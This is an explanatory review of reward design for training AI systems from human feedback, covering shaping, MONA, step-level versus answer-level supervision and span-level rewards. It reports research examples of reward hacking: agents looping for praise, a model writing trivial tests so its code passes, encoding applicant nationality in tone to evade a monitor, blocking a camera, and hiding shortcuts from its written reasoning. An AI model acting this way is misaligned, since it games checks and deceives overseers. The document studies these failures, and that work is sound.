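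### When praise rewards going in circles

A more serious mistake is to add the labels up as rewards, which is how the laundry robot could collect extra reward by dropping a shirt and gripping it again. Suppose the robot has to carry a folded shirt three steps to a cupboard. Its owner gives +1 for each step towards the cupboard, −0.5 for each step away, and +5 for putting the shirt inside, which ends the episode. The robot can instead step forward and back forever, gaining 0.5 for each pair of steps.

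| Discount factor | Return for putting the shirt away | Return for stepping back and forth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.4 | 2.9 |
| 0.99 | 7.8 | 25.4 |
| 1 | 8 | No limit |

If future labels count enough in the robot's choices, it will never put the shirt away. TAMER avoids this problem by using a discount factor of 0, so only the label for the next step counts. A step forward always has a better label than a step back, so the robot reaches the cupboard.

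In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone called these loops "positive circuits" and showed that real feedback produces them. Of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents, 45 gave more praise than punishment in total. Knox and Stone then trained new agents to maximise the feedback predicted by models of 19 Mountain Car trainers, using different discount factors. With a discount factor of 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and with 0.99, 18 did. The agents often started well and then got worse as they found ways to collect more praise. Knox and Stone watched agents trained on five of the models, and all went in circles. However, the original trainers had been teaching agents that maximised only immediate feedback, and they might have rated differently if they had seen the circling.

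Hand-written rewards can cause the same problem. In one early experiment, a learner that earned rewards for cycling towards a goal learned to ride in a loop. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe to add. Give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and reward each move from $s$ to $s'$ with the change in potential:

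$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

This is potential-based shaping. It works because the potentials of all the states in between cancel when the rewards are added up over an episode of $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero when the episode ends, the extra rewards total $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the robot did, so they can't change which policy is best. For the laundry robot, the potential could be minus the number of steps left to the cupboard. With no discount, a step forward then earns +1 and a step back earns −1, so going in a circle earns nothing overall. The owner's labels caused a loop because the punishment for going back was only half the praise for going forward.

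Ng and colleagues also proved that this condition is necessary. Any other extra reward that depends on the move could lead the learner to a worse policy in some task, unless the designer knows more about how that task works. Wiewiora later proved, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, that a learner given potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that starts with the potentials built into its value estimates, so these rewards give the learner a head start without changing its goal.

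Shaping also explains why advantages can serve as rewards, as Jia and colleagues proved. The best policy's advantages equal the true rewards plus a shaping term in which $\Phi$ is the best possible value of each state. But a trainer who gave such labels would never praise anything, because the best action would get 0 and every other action a negative number. Since nearly all trainers give more praise than punishment, adding up their raw feedback is unsafe even if they can tell good actions from bad ones.

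An agent that cares only about immediate feedback avoids loops, but people can teach it less. A robot that knows only which steps its owner praises may get stuck if a chair blocks the usual route, whereas one that knows the shirt belongs in the cupboard can look for a detour. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) let agents look further ahead by no longer treating the goal as the end of the task. If the laundry robot gets another shirt after putting one away, it earns 8 every four steps by doing its job and only 1 by stepping back and forth. Agents learned from human feedback this way in several user studies. The surplus of praise still caused problems when the agent mostly updated its estimates for states near its current one, as agents in large environments usually have to.

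### Ratings that change over a session

Knox and Stone suspected in 2009 that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) looked for this in data from 50 people who had each rated agents in three video games, for five minutes in one game and ten in each of the others. Each rating covered three consecutive images and the agent's actions. Ji and Chen plotted the rated behaviour so that similar pieces were close together, and nearby pieces often had very different ratings. In the examples they examined, people gave very different ratings to nearly identical scenes at least 100 time steps apart. The pattern was weaker in a bowling game than in the treasure-finding and hide-and-seek games, which required exploration.

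Ji and Chen think that people reward exploration early on and later expect the agent to head for its goal. Their plots are consistent with that, but people could also rate inconsistently because they were tired or distracted. The plots don't show how often ratings disagreed, so they can't show how much of the variation came from changing standards.

Pref-GUIDE assumes that people rate fairly consistently over five seconds. It turns ten consecutive ratings from a five-second window into 45 pairwise comparisons, treating two ratings as a tie if they differ by less than 5% of the scale. A reward model learns from these comparisons, so a person can be strict at the start of a session and lenient at the end without making the comparisons inconsistent. Removing either the five-second limit or the allowance for ties made the agents perform worse.

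This worked better than learning the ratings directly when the feedback came from the 15 people with the highest scores on cognitive tests. With feedback from all 50 people, it did slightly worse than direct learning in the treasure game. Ji and Chen then trained a separate reward model for each person and had the models vote on each comparison. Agents trained on the votes did best in all three games, and in the treasure and hide-and-seek games they also beat agents trained with expert-designed rewards. However, the votes required more than eight hours of human time per game, since 50 people each spent ten minutes rating.

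Some actions are hard to judge even for a consistent labeller. Zhang and colleagues point out that when a robot has many joints and a body unlike a human's, people may struggle to tell whether one of its movements is good. Grouping the questions by episode, as Guan and colleagues did, saves the labeller from working out a new scene for every question. But they still have to judge for themselves what would have happened if the robot had acted differently.

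### Asking people to look ahead

A label can reflect a step's consequences only if the labeller predicts them or waits to see them. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) argue in *MONA* that relying on predictions can be safer. They are concerned about reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward by doing something its designers would not want. A system that learns from later results may discover a plan that scores well for reasons nobody understands. Labelling every step doesn't prevent this if training also passes later rewards back to earlier steps, because an early step can then be rewarded for making a later evaluation easier to cheat.

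MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It trains the policy to choose the action with the highest immediate reward plus approval:

$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_a\big[r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a)\big]$$

The reward $r^I$ measures what the action achieves immediately. The approval $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later, made without seeing what the system goes on to do. The policy can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps that seem useful to the overseer. TAMER also chooses actions by their immediate feedback, but Knox and Stone wanted to make learning easier, while Farquhar and colleagues want to stop the system from benefiting from its own later cheating.

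Three experiments compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same rewards for each step. In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program. Another language model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. The program's score depended on how many of those tests it passed. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivial to pass. For example, if the problem is to recognise triangles with two equal sides and every test uses such a triangle, a program that always answers "yes" passes them all. With MONA, the model's programs scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of thorough ones.

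In the second task, a language model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality and then made a decision using only the new text. Farquhar and colleagues designed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary system learned to signal nationality through the tone of its rewrite. It described the finances favourably for a Welsh applicant, whom it should accept, and more critically for an English applicant with the same finances. It almost never triggered the monitor, and it scored higher than is possible without using nationality. MONA scored about as well as a system can without that information, and changing the applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

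The monitor probably didn't teach the ordinary system to hide nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still encoded it in the tone. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

The third task was a small grid world in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, so an agent could earn more reward by blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes. MONA's agent did the task as intended, while agents that looked far enough ahead learned to block the camera. The researchers also added random noise to the approval to make it less accurate. With more noise, agents had to plan further ahead to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, some planning distance gave good results without cheating.

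Language models or a calculation, rather than people, provided the approval in these experiments, so the results don't show how well human labellers would predict consequences. The experiments also show that approval has to be independent of later results. When Farquhar and colleagues instead based approval on the decision a fixed copy of the loan model made from each rewritten application, the system learned to influence that copy through the tone of its rewrites, and nationality affected the decisions again. The same objection applies to methods that label reasoning steps automatically by checking how solutions turn out.

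MONA can't prevent cheating that takes only one step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer, and a chatbot could flatter a user in a single reply. The system also has an incentive to make its actions look better to the overseer than they are.

MONA also gives up good plans that the overseer doesn't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in one of the games AlphaGo, a Go program, played when it beat Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players thought the move was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant, and an overseer would have been unlikely to approve it in advance. MONA can still do better than copying an expert. If the approval accurately reflects how well the expert would do from the next state, the trained policy is guaranteed to get at least as much reward as the expert. The researchers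 did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because developers could still usually detect reward hacking and fix it.

The method also depends on how much behaviour counts as one step. Farquhar and colleagues advise using the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately, as long as the system can't do unacceptable harm within it.

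## Marking the steps of a chain of reasoning

Written solutions are easier for people to judge than the behaviour of game-playing agents in two ways. Labellers don't have to react within a fraction of a second, because the text stays on the screen, and they can read everything that led up to a line before judging it. In 2022 and 2023, teams at DeepMind and OpenAI had people judge language models' maths solutions line by line, and tested whether this was more useful than checking the final answers.

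### Lines and labels

Both teams treated each line of text as a step. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, used school problems whose reference solutions already had one step per line. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used harder competition problems, and first fine-tuned their model to write one step per line by training it on correct solutions in that layout.

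Uesato and colleagues showed labellers the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and asked them to find the first line with a major mistake. A mistake was major if the line contained wrong information, or if the model would have to undo the line to reach the correct solution. The researchers then marked every line before the mistake "correct" and the rest "incorrect". Each label therefore covers the whole solution up to that line.

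Lightman and colleagues gave their labellers the correct final answer but not a reference solution, which might have biased them towards one method. Labellers marked a line neutral if it was correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify, and positive if it also made progress. They marked any other line negative and stopped at the first negative line.

The table applies both schemes to an invented solution of $2(x+1)-(x-3)=9$. In line 3, the last sign on the left side should be a plus, and the correct answer is $x=4$.

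| Line | Text | Uesato and colleagues | Lightman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | We need to solve $2(x+1)-(x-3)=9$ | Correct | Neutral |
| 2 | Expanding gives $2x+2-(x-3)=9$ | Correct | Positive |
| 3 | Removing the brackets gives $2x+2-x-3=9$ | Incorrect | Negative |
| 4 | Collecting terms gives $x-1=9$ | Incorrect | No label |
| 5 | So $x=10$ | Incorrect | No label |

Neither scheme requires labellers to judge whether line 4 is a valid deduction from a wrong line, so both avoid the ambiguity of the ten-line solution with the missing minus sign. Schemes that label every line need a rule for such cases. *VersaPRM* (2025) sorts lines into GOOD, OK and BAD. A GOOD line can correct an earlier mistake or follow a sensible approach that turns out not to work, while a line that would take a lot of effort to check counts as BAD. Lightman and colleagues had a similar requirement, so a correct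 line with a difficult calculation could get a negative label. These labels therefore measure how easy the reasoning is to check as well as whether it is right.

Labellers do less work if they stop at the first error. Lightman and colleagues initially had people judge several possible next lines at each point and then continue from an acceptable one, a phase that produced about 5% of their labels. Many of the alternatives were repetitive, and some solutions kept adding reasonable statements without making progress. The researchers switched to showing complete solutions and ending the task at the first negative line. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) points out that if every line has the same chance of error, the position of the first error follows a geometric distribution. With a 10% chance per line, a labeller who stops at the first error judges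 fewer than ten lines of a 30-line solution on average.

Lightman and colleagues also wanted a fair comparison with outcome labels. If a solution is right, both kinds of label give the reward model the same information, that every line is correct. If it is wrong, both indicate that it contains a mistake, and the step labels add only the mistake's location. Without an answer key, the human effort should also be similar, because anyone checking a whole solution has to look for its first mistake.

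### From line scores to one score

A process reward model gives one score per line, but choosing between solutions requires a single number for each. Lightman and colleagues used the probability that every line is correct, which they calculated by multiplying the line scores. The chain rule of probability explains when this works:

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ lines correct})=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(\text{line } t \text{ correct}\mid\text{all earlier lines correct})$$

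Stopping at the first error fits this formula well. Every labelled line follows only correct lines, so the model learns the conditional probabilities on the right-hand side.

With the labels that Uesato and colleagues used, the score after the last line can serve as the score for the whole solution, because their model estimates after each line whether everything so far is correct. Another option is to take the lowest score, which treats a solution as only as good as its weakest line.

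The next table shows the results of applying all three rules to the faulty five-line solution and to a correct one, using made-up scores. One reward model judges each line separately, and the other judges whether all the lines so far are correct.

| | Correct solution, lines judged separately | Faulty solution, lines judged separately | Faulty solution, everything so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
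| Line 2 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Line 3 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Line 4 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| Line 5 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| **Product** | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.0004 |
| **Minimum** | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| **Last** | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

Using the last score fails if the model scores each line separately, because line 5 follows correctly from line 4 and so gets a high score despite the earlier mistake. It works if each score covers all the lines so far, but multiplying those scores counts the same mistake three times.

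The product and the minimum detect the mistake in both cases. They also protect against bad scores after an error, where the model of Lightman and colleagues had no training labels, because high scores on later steps can't raise a product or a minimum.

Multiplying the line scores penalises long solutions. Thirty lines with a score of 0.98 each have a product of 0.55, the same as a five-line solution with one very doubtful line at 0.6 and four at 0.98. Taking the minimum score avoids this bias, but it ignores how doubts add up across lines. Ten lines at 0.9 have a minimum of 0.9, even though the chance that all ten are correct is only 35%.

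In practice the choice made little difference. Lightman and colleagues tried both the product and the minimum of the step scores, counting neutral labels as either positive or negative. The four combinations solved between 77.4% and 78.2% of 500 test problems, a difference of four problems. The product with neutral labels counted as positive scored highest, and they used it for their main results.

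### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Uesato and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on the school math problems in GSM8K and measured two kinds of error. The final-answer error is the share of test problems with a wrong answer. The trace error is the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains at least one wrong line. People judged the trace error on 200 such problems for each of ten systems.

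The outcome-based policy started from a prompt with five worked examples. It generated 96 solutions to each problem, trained on those that reached the right answer, and repeated the cycle. The process-based policy learned by imitating human-written solutions from GSM8K. At test time, each system generated 96 solutions and chose one by majority vote or with a reward model. The reward models weighted the votes for each answer, then picked the highest-scoring solution with the winning answer.

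| Training of the policy | Choice among 96 solutions | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

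The two policies got a similar number of answers wrong, but the one trained on final answers reached right answers through faulty reasoning much more often. In one problem, it had to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days if he uses six a day. It wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and got the right answer, 12, so a check of the final answer alone would reward this solution in full.

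Most of the difference comes from imitating human solutions, though this result is often cited in favour of marking steps. Only the reward model differs between the last two rows, so comparing them isolates the effect of the marks. The process reward model lowered final-answer error by 0.7 percentage points, or about nine test problems. It lowered trace error by 0.9 points, or about two solutions in 200. The labellers disagreed about far more solutions than that, so the experiment can't show that the marks helped.

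The outcome reward model did well because it had learned to judge steps on its own. Its scores agreed with human labels for the steps 85% of the time, but only 77% of the time with the final-answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally. They warn that the result may be particular to maths, where bad reasoning seldom leads to a right answer.

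The process reward model also had little human data, only 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions, so the researchers started it as a copy of the outcome reward model. The comparison was therefore between outcome labels alone and outcome labels with some step labels added.

Good labels were hard to collect even for school maths. Only 21 of 91 candidates passed a test that required them to find the first mistake in three out of four solutions, and the researchers later discarded the work of four who had passed. The remaining labellers agreed 92% of the time about where the first mistake was. In the final evaluation, where every solution had a right answer, they agreed 87% of the time about whether the reasoning was sound. Most of these solutions were sound, so much of that agreement could be expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.34, where 1 would be perfect. So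 labellers were least reliable on solutions with right answers but faulty reasoning, which an answer check can't catch.

### Competition problems and PRM800K

Lightman and colleagues used a more capable model, GPT-4, and far more labels. They collected 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. Removing quality checks and unfinished tasks left about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, which they released as PRM800K. Before starting, labellers had to agree with the researchers' marks at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions, and the researchers kept checking their work afterwards.

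Most of the labelled solutions had wrong final answers but high scores from the current reward model. The reward model must have misjudged at least one line in each of these, so labelling them was likely to improve it. Each of the ten labelling rounds used a newly trained reward model to select solutions. Only 14% of the labelled solutions ended in the right answer, although 73% of the labelled lines were correct.

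To compare the two kinds of supervision, the researchers generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems and used each reward model to choose one, a method known as best-of-N selection. According to the 2024 version of Lightman and colleagues' paper, the process reward model's choice had the right answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome reward model and 69.6% for a majority vote. The process reward model's lead over both grew with the number of solutions to choose from.

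The process reward model also did better on 234 questions from recent physics, chemistry, calculus and maths exams, getting 72.9% right compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model. However, *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues in which process reward models mostly failed to generalise to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. Ordinary language models asked to criticise each step did better.

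### Different data and unequal labour

The gap between 78.2% and 72.4% doesn't measure the value of step labels alone, because the two reward models learned from different solutions. The outcome reward model learned from 100 randomly chosen solutions per problem, a training set more than ten times as large as that of the process reward model, whose solutions were selected to contain difficult mistakes. Lightman and colleagues couldn't simply train the outcome reward model on PRM800K, because nearly all of the solutions in it are wrong. Adding random solutions to balance the dataset didn't improve the model.

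They addressed the problem with a smaller experiment in which the large process reward model replaced the human labellers. A small language model wrote between 1 and 200 solutions per problem, and the researchers trained three reward models on the same solutions:

| Reward model | Label for each solution |
|---|---|
| Process | The large model's marks, up to the first line it rejected |
| Outcome, same judge | "Correct" only if the large model accepted every line |
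| Outcome, answer key | Whether the final answer was right |

The process reward model clearly beat the other two at every amount of data. The comparison with the second row is the most useful, because both sets of labels come from the same judge and differ only in whether they show where the mistake is. It is good evidence that knowing the location of an error helps a reward model learn. The model in the second row also beat the one in the third, because an answer key accepts solutions that reach the right answer by luck.

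The experiment equalised the number of solutions but not the human effort. In the main comparison, the process reward model required 800,000 human judgments, while the outcome labels came from an automatic check and required no human labelling. The argument that both kinds of label take people about the same effort applies only to tasks without an answer key, and MATH has one. The simulated judge also doesn't reproduce the mistakes people make when they are tired or misread a line, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit would remain with human labellers.

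Lightman and colleagues also used the simulation to test a way of choosing which solutions to label. For each problem, a small reward model scored 1,000 solutions. Of those selected for labelling, 80% were the wrong-answer solutions that the model rated most convincing, and the rest were the most convincing of the remaining solutions. From the slopes of the learning curves, they estimated that labelling this selection was 2.6 times as efficient as labelling solutions chosen at random.

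"Let's Verify Step by Step" did not use human labelers to measure the gain from selecting which solutions to label, because collecting a second large set of human labels would have cost too much. When the selecting model was retrained between rounds, as it had been for PRM800K, training became unstable and the results were no better. The method also needs an answer key to find the wrong solutions, so it can't be used directly on tasks where step labels are the only option.

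Lightman and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that their results differ from those of Uesato and colleagues because they used more step labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 80 times as many as the earlier study. Lightman and colleagues' learning curves suggest that a few step labels work about as well as many outcome labels, and that step labels work better than outcome labels as the number of step labels grows.

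### Choosing a solution and training a policy

A reward model that picks good solutions won't necessarily train a good policy. In best-of-N selection, the solutions already exist, and the reward model only has to rank them. In reinforcement learning, the policy changes in response to the scores and can learn to make whatever mistakes the reward model misses.

Lightman and colleagues give an example of such a mistake. Alice moves a random ball from her bag, which has one ball in each of five colours, to Bob's identical bag. Bob then moves a random ball back, and the problem asks for the chance that both bags end up as they started. The model's solution counted five ways to swap matching balls, one for each colour, out of 30 possible swaps, which gives 1 in 6. But Bob has two balls of the matching colour to choose from, so the right answer is 1 in 3. The process reward model accepted the faulty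 step, so training a policy on its scores would not discourage this mistake.

Selecting among many solutions can also expose such weaknesses. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the outcome reward model did slightly worse as the number of solutions grew, because a larger pool was more likely to include a wrong solution that it scored too highly. The process reward model didn't have this problem, which is a good sign for its use in reinforcement learning, but Lightman and colleagues deliberately left that for later work.

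Uesato and colleagues trained policies with both kinds of reward model. With the outcome reward model, the policy learned from the best of 96 complete solutions, while with the process reward model it built each solution line by line, choosing the best of 96 candidates for each line. After imitation training, the outcome method reached a final-answer error of 12.7% and a trace error of 3.4%, compared with 12.9% and 3.8% for the process method, so step labels brought no measurable benefit.

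In line-by-line selection, the 96 candidates for a line often all made the same mistake, so there was no good one to choose. Complete solutions varied more because small differences in early lines led to different continuations.

### Training on answers that a program can check

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) showed that outcome labels alone could produce large gains in reasoning. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, without any human-written solutions. It rewarded maths answers that matched the answer key and programs that passed their tests. The only other reward was for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right format. During training, the model's score on the 2024 AIME maths competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% with a majority vote over several attempts.

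DeepSeek chose not to use trained reward models for reasoning tasks, whether they scored outcomes or steps, because it had found that policies learn to exploit them in large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining the reward models also takes computing power and complicates the process. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the problems DeepSeek reported from an early attempt with process reward models. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a small step or judge whether an intermediate step is correct, and model-based step rewards "inevitably" led to reward hacking.

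The objection about reward hacking applies to any trained reward model, so it is a reason to prefer an answer key where one exists. It doesn't show that step labels are worse than outcome labels where people have to provide both. The objections about steps are specific to process supervision, and they became more serious as models produced longer reasoning. R1-Zero learned to stop partway through a solution and go back to revise earlier steps. The rule of stopping at the first error works badly for such a solution, because it treats everything after a mistake as wrong even if the model corrects it two lines later.

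Other researchers have run into the same difficulties. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tested many kinds of step reward, with steps divided by sentence, line or explicit marker. The rewards came from language models, fixed rules and measures of uncertainty. None worked on either dataset at any of the three model sizes tested, and a reward that seemed sensible for algebra didn't suit logic problems. The tests didn't use human step labels, so they are evidence about automated substitutes for them. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a policy trained directly on a process reward model's scores can exploit that model's quirks without reasoning any better.

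R1-Zero's success fits the earlier finding that a model trained on final answers can get them right, although Jia, Rakhlin and Xie's theorem on outcome labels doesn't cover solutions this long. But a high AIME score doesn't show that the reasoning behind the answers is sound, and Uesato and colleagues found that this was the main difference between training on final answers and training on steps. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the model, reports that training on checkable answers still captures intermediate reasoning steps poorly.

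Lightman and colleagues argued that process supervision is safer because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. This assumes that the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer, and Uesato and colleagues had already cautioned that it might not. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes a small training run that put pressure on a model's written reasoning. Terms related to taking shortcuts became 61% less frequent, even though signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

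### Tasks without an answer key

Uesato and colleagues suggested using outcome labels where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and step labels elsewhere. DeepSeek's experience supports the advice on outcome labels. It found no dependable automatic reward for tasks such as writing, so it used human-made examples and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred training steps. There is less evidence for the advice on step labels. Recent work shows that many fields need judgments of single steps, but not that human labels are the best way to train a model to make them.

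Step labels suit proofs because the problem already states the conclusion, so a bad proof can end with the same line as a good one and differ only in the earlier steps. If the proof is in a formal language, software can check every step. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a recent line of work that trains step-level verifiers with formal verification tools instead of human labels. Human labels are probably still most useful for proofs in ordinary language, where no program can settle whether a step follows. The results on MATH don't show how much they would help there, since its problems have final answers.

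In other fields, a step can be wrong in more than one way. *PRO-Step* (2026) deals with systems that look up documents as they reason. Each step must be logically valid and match the retrieved text, so a single mark for "correct" wouldn't show which requirement a step had failed. *BioPRM* (2026) checks biological laboratory protocols with a model that predicts a verdict for each step, the type of error, and a separate verdict for the whole protocol.

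A separate score for the whole is useful because scores for individual steps can't easily show that something is missing. *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024) gives an example from notes that a language model wrote about medical appointments. The reward model gave a very low score to a line that contained invented treatments for a patient's strained neck. The same note left out an MRI scan that belonged in the plan, but no line could be marked down for the omission. The reward model detected it with a completeness score for the whole medical problem.

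For agents that use tools or browse the web, even an expert may be unable to mark a single action as right or wrong. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes that developers have to estimate the quality of such actions from the outcome. Human labels are also expensive, so developers of maths models have moved towards automatic step labels, which *MM-PRM* (2025) describes as easier to produce in large numbers.

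Human labels can still be valuable for testing reward models, which takes far fewer labels than training them. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) provides solutions with annotated errors, which researchers can use to test whether a model trained on PRM800K also recognises bad reasoning outside maths. If it does, the 800,000 labels could be useful well beyond the competition problems they came from. Otherwise, each new field may need its own experts to mark steps. Finding them could be hard, since Uesato and colleagues had to turn away three-quarters of their candidates even for school maths.

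## Marking sentences and phrases in long answers

Most chatbot answers have no written steps of reasoning to mark. A reply about history may run to several paragraphs, with one false sentence, one irrelevant sentence and nothing wrong with the rest. Usually a labeller reads two such replies and picks the better one. If one has a wrong date and the other leaves out half the answer, the choice shows only which fault the labeller minded more. The reward model has to learn from many other choices that the wrong date was a fault.

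False statements also take up very little of the text. In *BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the language model Qwen3-8B answered financial questions from supplied documents. On average, only 2.77% of an answer's tokens were part of unsupported claims, but 94.7% of the sets of eight answers to the same question contained at least one such claim. A penalty on the whole answer therefore falls almost entirely on text that contains no unsupported claims.

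### Three kinds of error at three lengths

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had a small language model answer factual questions in a short paragraph, using Wikipedia passages supplied with each question. Labellers highlighted every faulty span, chose its error type, noted any missing information and wrote a corrected answer.

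| Error type | Unit that gets a score | Agreement between two labellers | Weight in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Part of a sentence, cut at commas and semicolons | 83% | 0.3 |
| False or unverifiable fact | Sentence | 92% | 0.5 |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 85% | 0.3 |

The researchers chose these units after seeing where labellers agreed. Two people rarely highlighted exactly the same words, but they usually agreed on which sentence, or part of one, contained the error. The agreement percentages don't correct for chance.

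A separate reward model learned each error type. The first two give each unit +1 if they find no error and −1 if they find one. The third gives the whole answer a score for completeness, which it learned from pairs of answers that the researchers ranked automatically using the labellers' corrections. During training, token $t$ receives

$$r_t=\sum_{k=1}^{3} w_k\sum_{j}\mathbb 1(t=T_j^k)\,R_k(x,y,j)$$

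where $R_k(x,y,j)$ is the score of unit $j$ for error type $k$, $w_k$ is the weight, and $T_j^k$ is the position of the unit's last token. Each score therefore arrives as soon as its unit ends, and most tokens receive nothing directly. A further penalty, left out here, keeps the policy close to the original model. PPO then trains the policy on these rewards.

### One false sentence in four

Suppose a model describes the Moon in four sentences, each with a 90% chance of being true independently of the others, and the third turns out to be false. A whole-answer label gives 1 if all four sentences are true and 0 otherwise, so the expected score is $0.9^4\approx0.66$. A sentence label gives +0.5 for a true sentence and −0.5 for a false one, the weighted scores Wu and colleagues used for facts, so the expected score is 0.4. The table shows the score minus the expected score, which is the signal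 used in training.

| Sentence | Whole-answer label | Sentence labels |
|---|---|---|
| The Moon circles the Earth about once a month | −0.66 | +0.1 |
| It is roughly a quarter as wide as the Earth | −0.66 | +0.1 |
| It gives off its own light | −0.66 | −0.9 |
| Its gravity raises the ocean tides | −0.66 | +0.1 |

The whole-answer column applies when every token gets the same advantage, as in GRPO, and the last column applies when the value function accounts for the 90% figure.

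Because PPO adds up the rewards, sentence labels can reward a policy for adding irrelevant sentences. An extra sentence that is true but off-topic earns 0.5 for accuracy and loses 0.3 for irrelevance, a net gain of 0.2. If a comma divides it into two irrelevant parts, it loses 0.3 for each, a net loss of 0.1. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance model, the average answer grew from 102 to 179 tokens, and the policy copied long stretches of the Wikipedia passages.

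### Marks against preferences

For comparison, the same labellers judged all six pairings of four answers to each question. This took about six minutes per question, about as long as marking and correcting a single answer.

The preferences were hard to predict, and the reward model trained on them agreed with people on 57.2% of pairs, when guessing would get 50%. The completeness model got 70.9% of its own pairs right. The fact model classified 77.8% of sentences correctly, but about 68% of its training sentences had no error, so a model that always predicted "no error" would probably score close to 68%.

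People then checked answers to 200 test questions. The policy trained on marks made fewer factual errors than the one trained on preferences, and fewer errors of relevance, repetition or coherence. Its answers were more complete in 19.5% of cases, less complete in 9.5% and tied in the rest. On overall quality, it won 61 comparisons (30.5%) and lost 49 (24.5%), a gap that could easily be chance. The marks clearly helped with the kinds of faults people had marked, but the evidence that they improved answers overall is weak.

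This experiment changed two things at once, the length of the units and the separation of error types. A second experiment by Wu and colleagues changed only the length. GPT-2 continued prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, and an automatic classifier scored the result. One version received a single score at the end. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the fall in toxicity since the sentence before:

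$$R_j=P(y_1,\dots,y_{j-1})-P(y_1,\dots,y_j)$$

Here $P$ is the toxicity of the text so far. When these rewards are summed, the middle terms cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping. Both versions therefore give the same final text the same total reward, apart from a constant, and differ only in when the reward arrives. Average toxicity, taking the worst of four samples, fell from 0.192 before training to 0.130 with a single score and 0.081 with sentence rewards. The texts were at most 48 tokens long and the researchers tuned each version separately, but the result agrees with SP3O's, where comparing single sentences for toxicity also gave an advantage.

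### Segment scores from whole-answer preferences

Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, kept ordinary preferences between whole answers and changed only what the reward model scores. They wanted units longer than a token, because many tokens are word fragments whose contribution depends on what comes next.

To cut the text, they measured how uncertain a language model was about each token before seeing it. The middle of a phrase is usually easy to predict, while the start of a new idea is not. A new segment begins wherever the uncertainty, measured as entropy, exceeds a cutoff of 1.75. The reward model scores each segment, and the average of the scores stands for the whole answer in the Bradley-Terry formula:

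$$e(x,y)=\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is a segment, $s_t$ is the prompt and the text before the segment, and $T$ is the number of segments.

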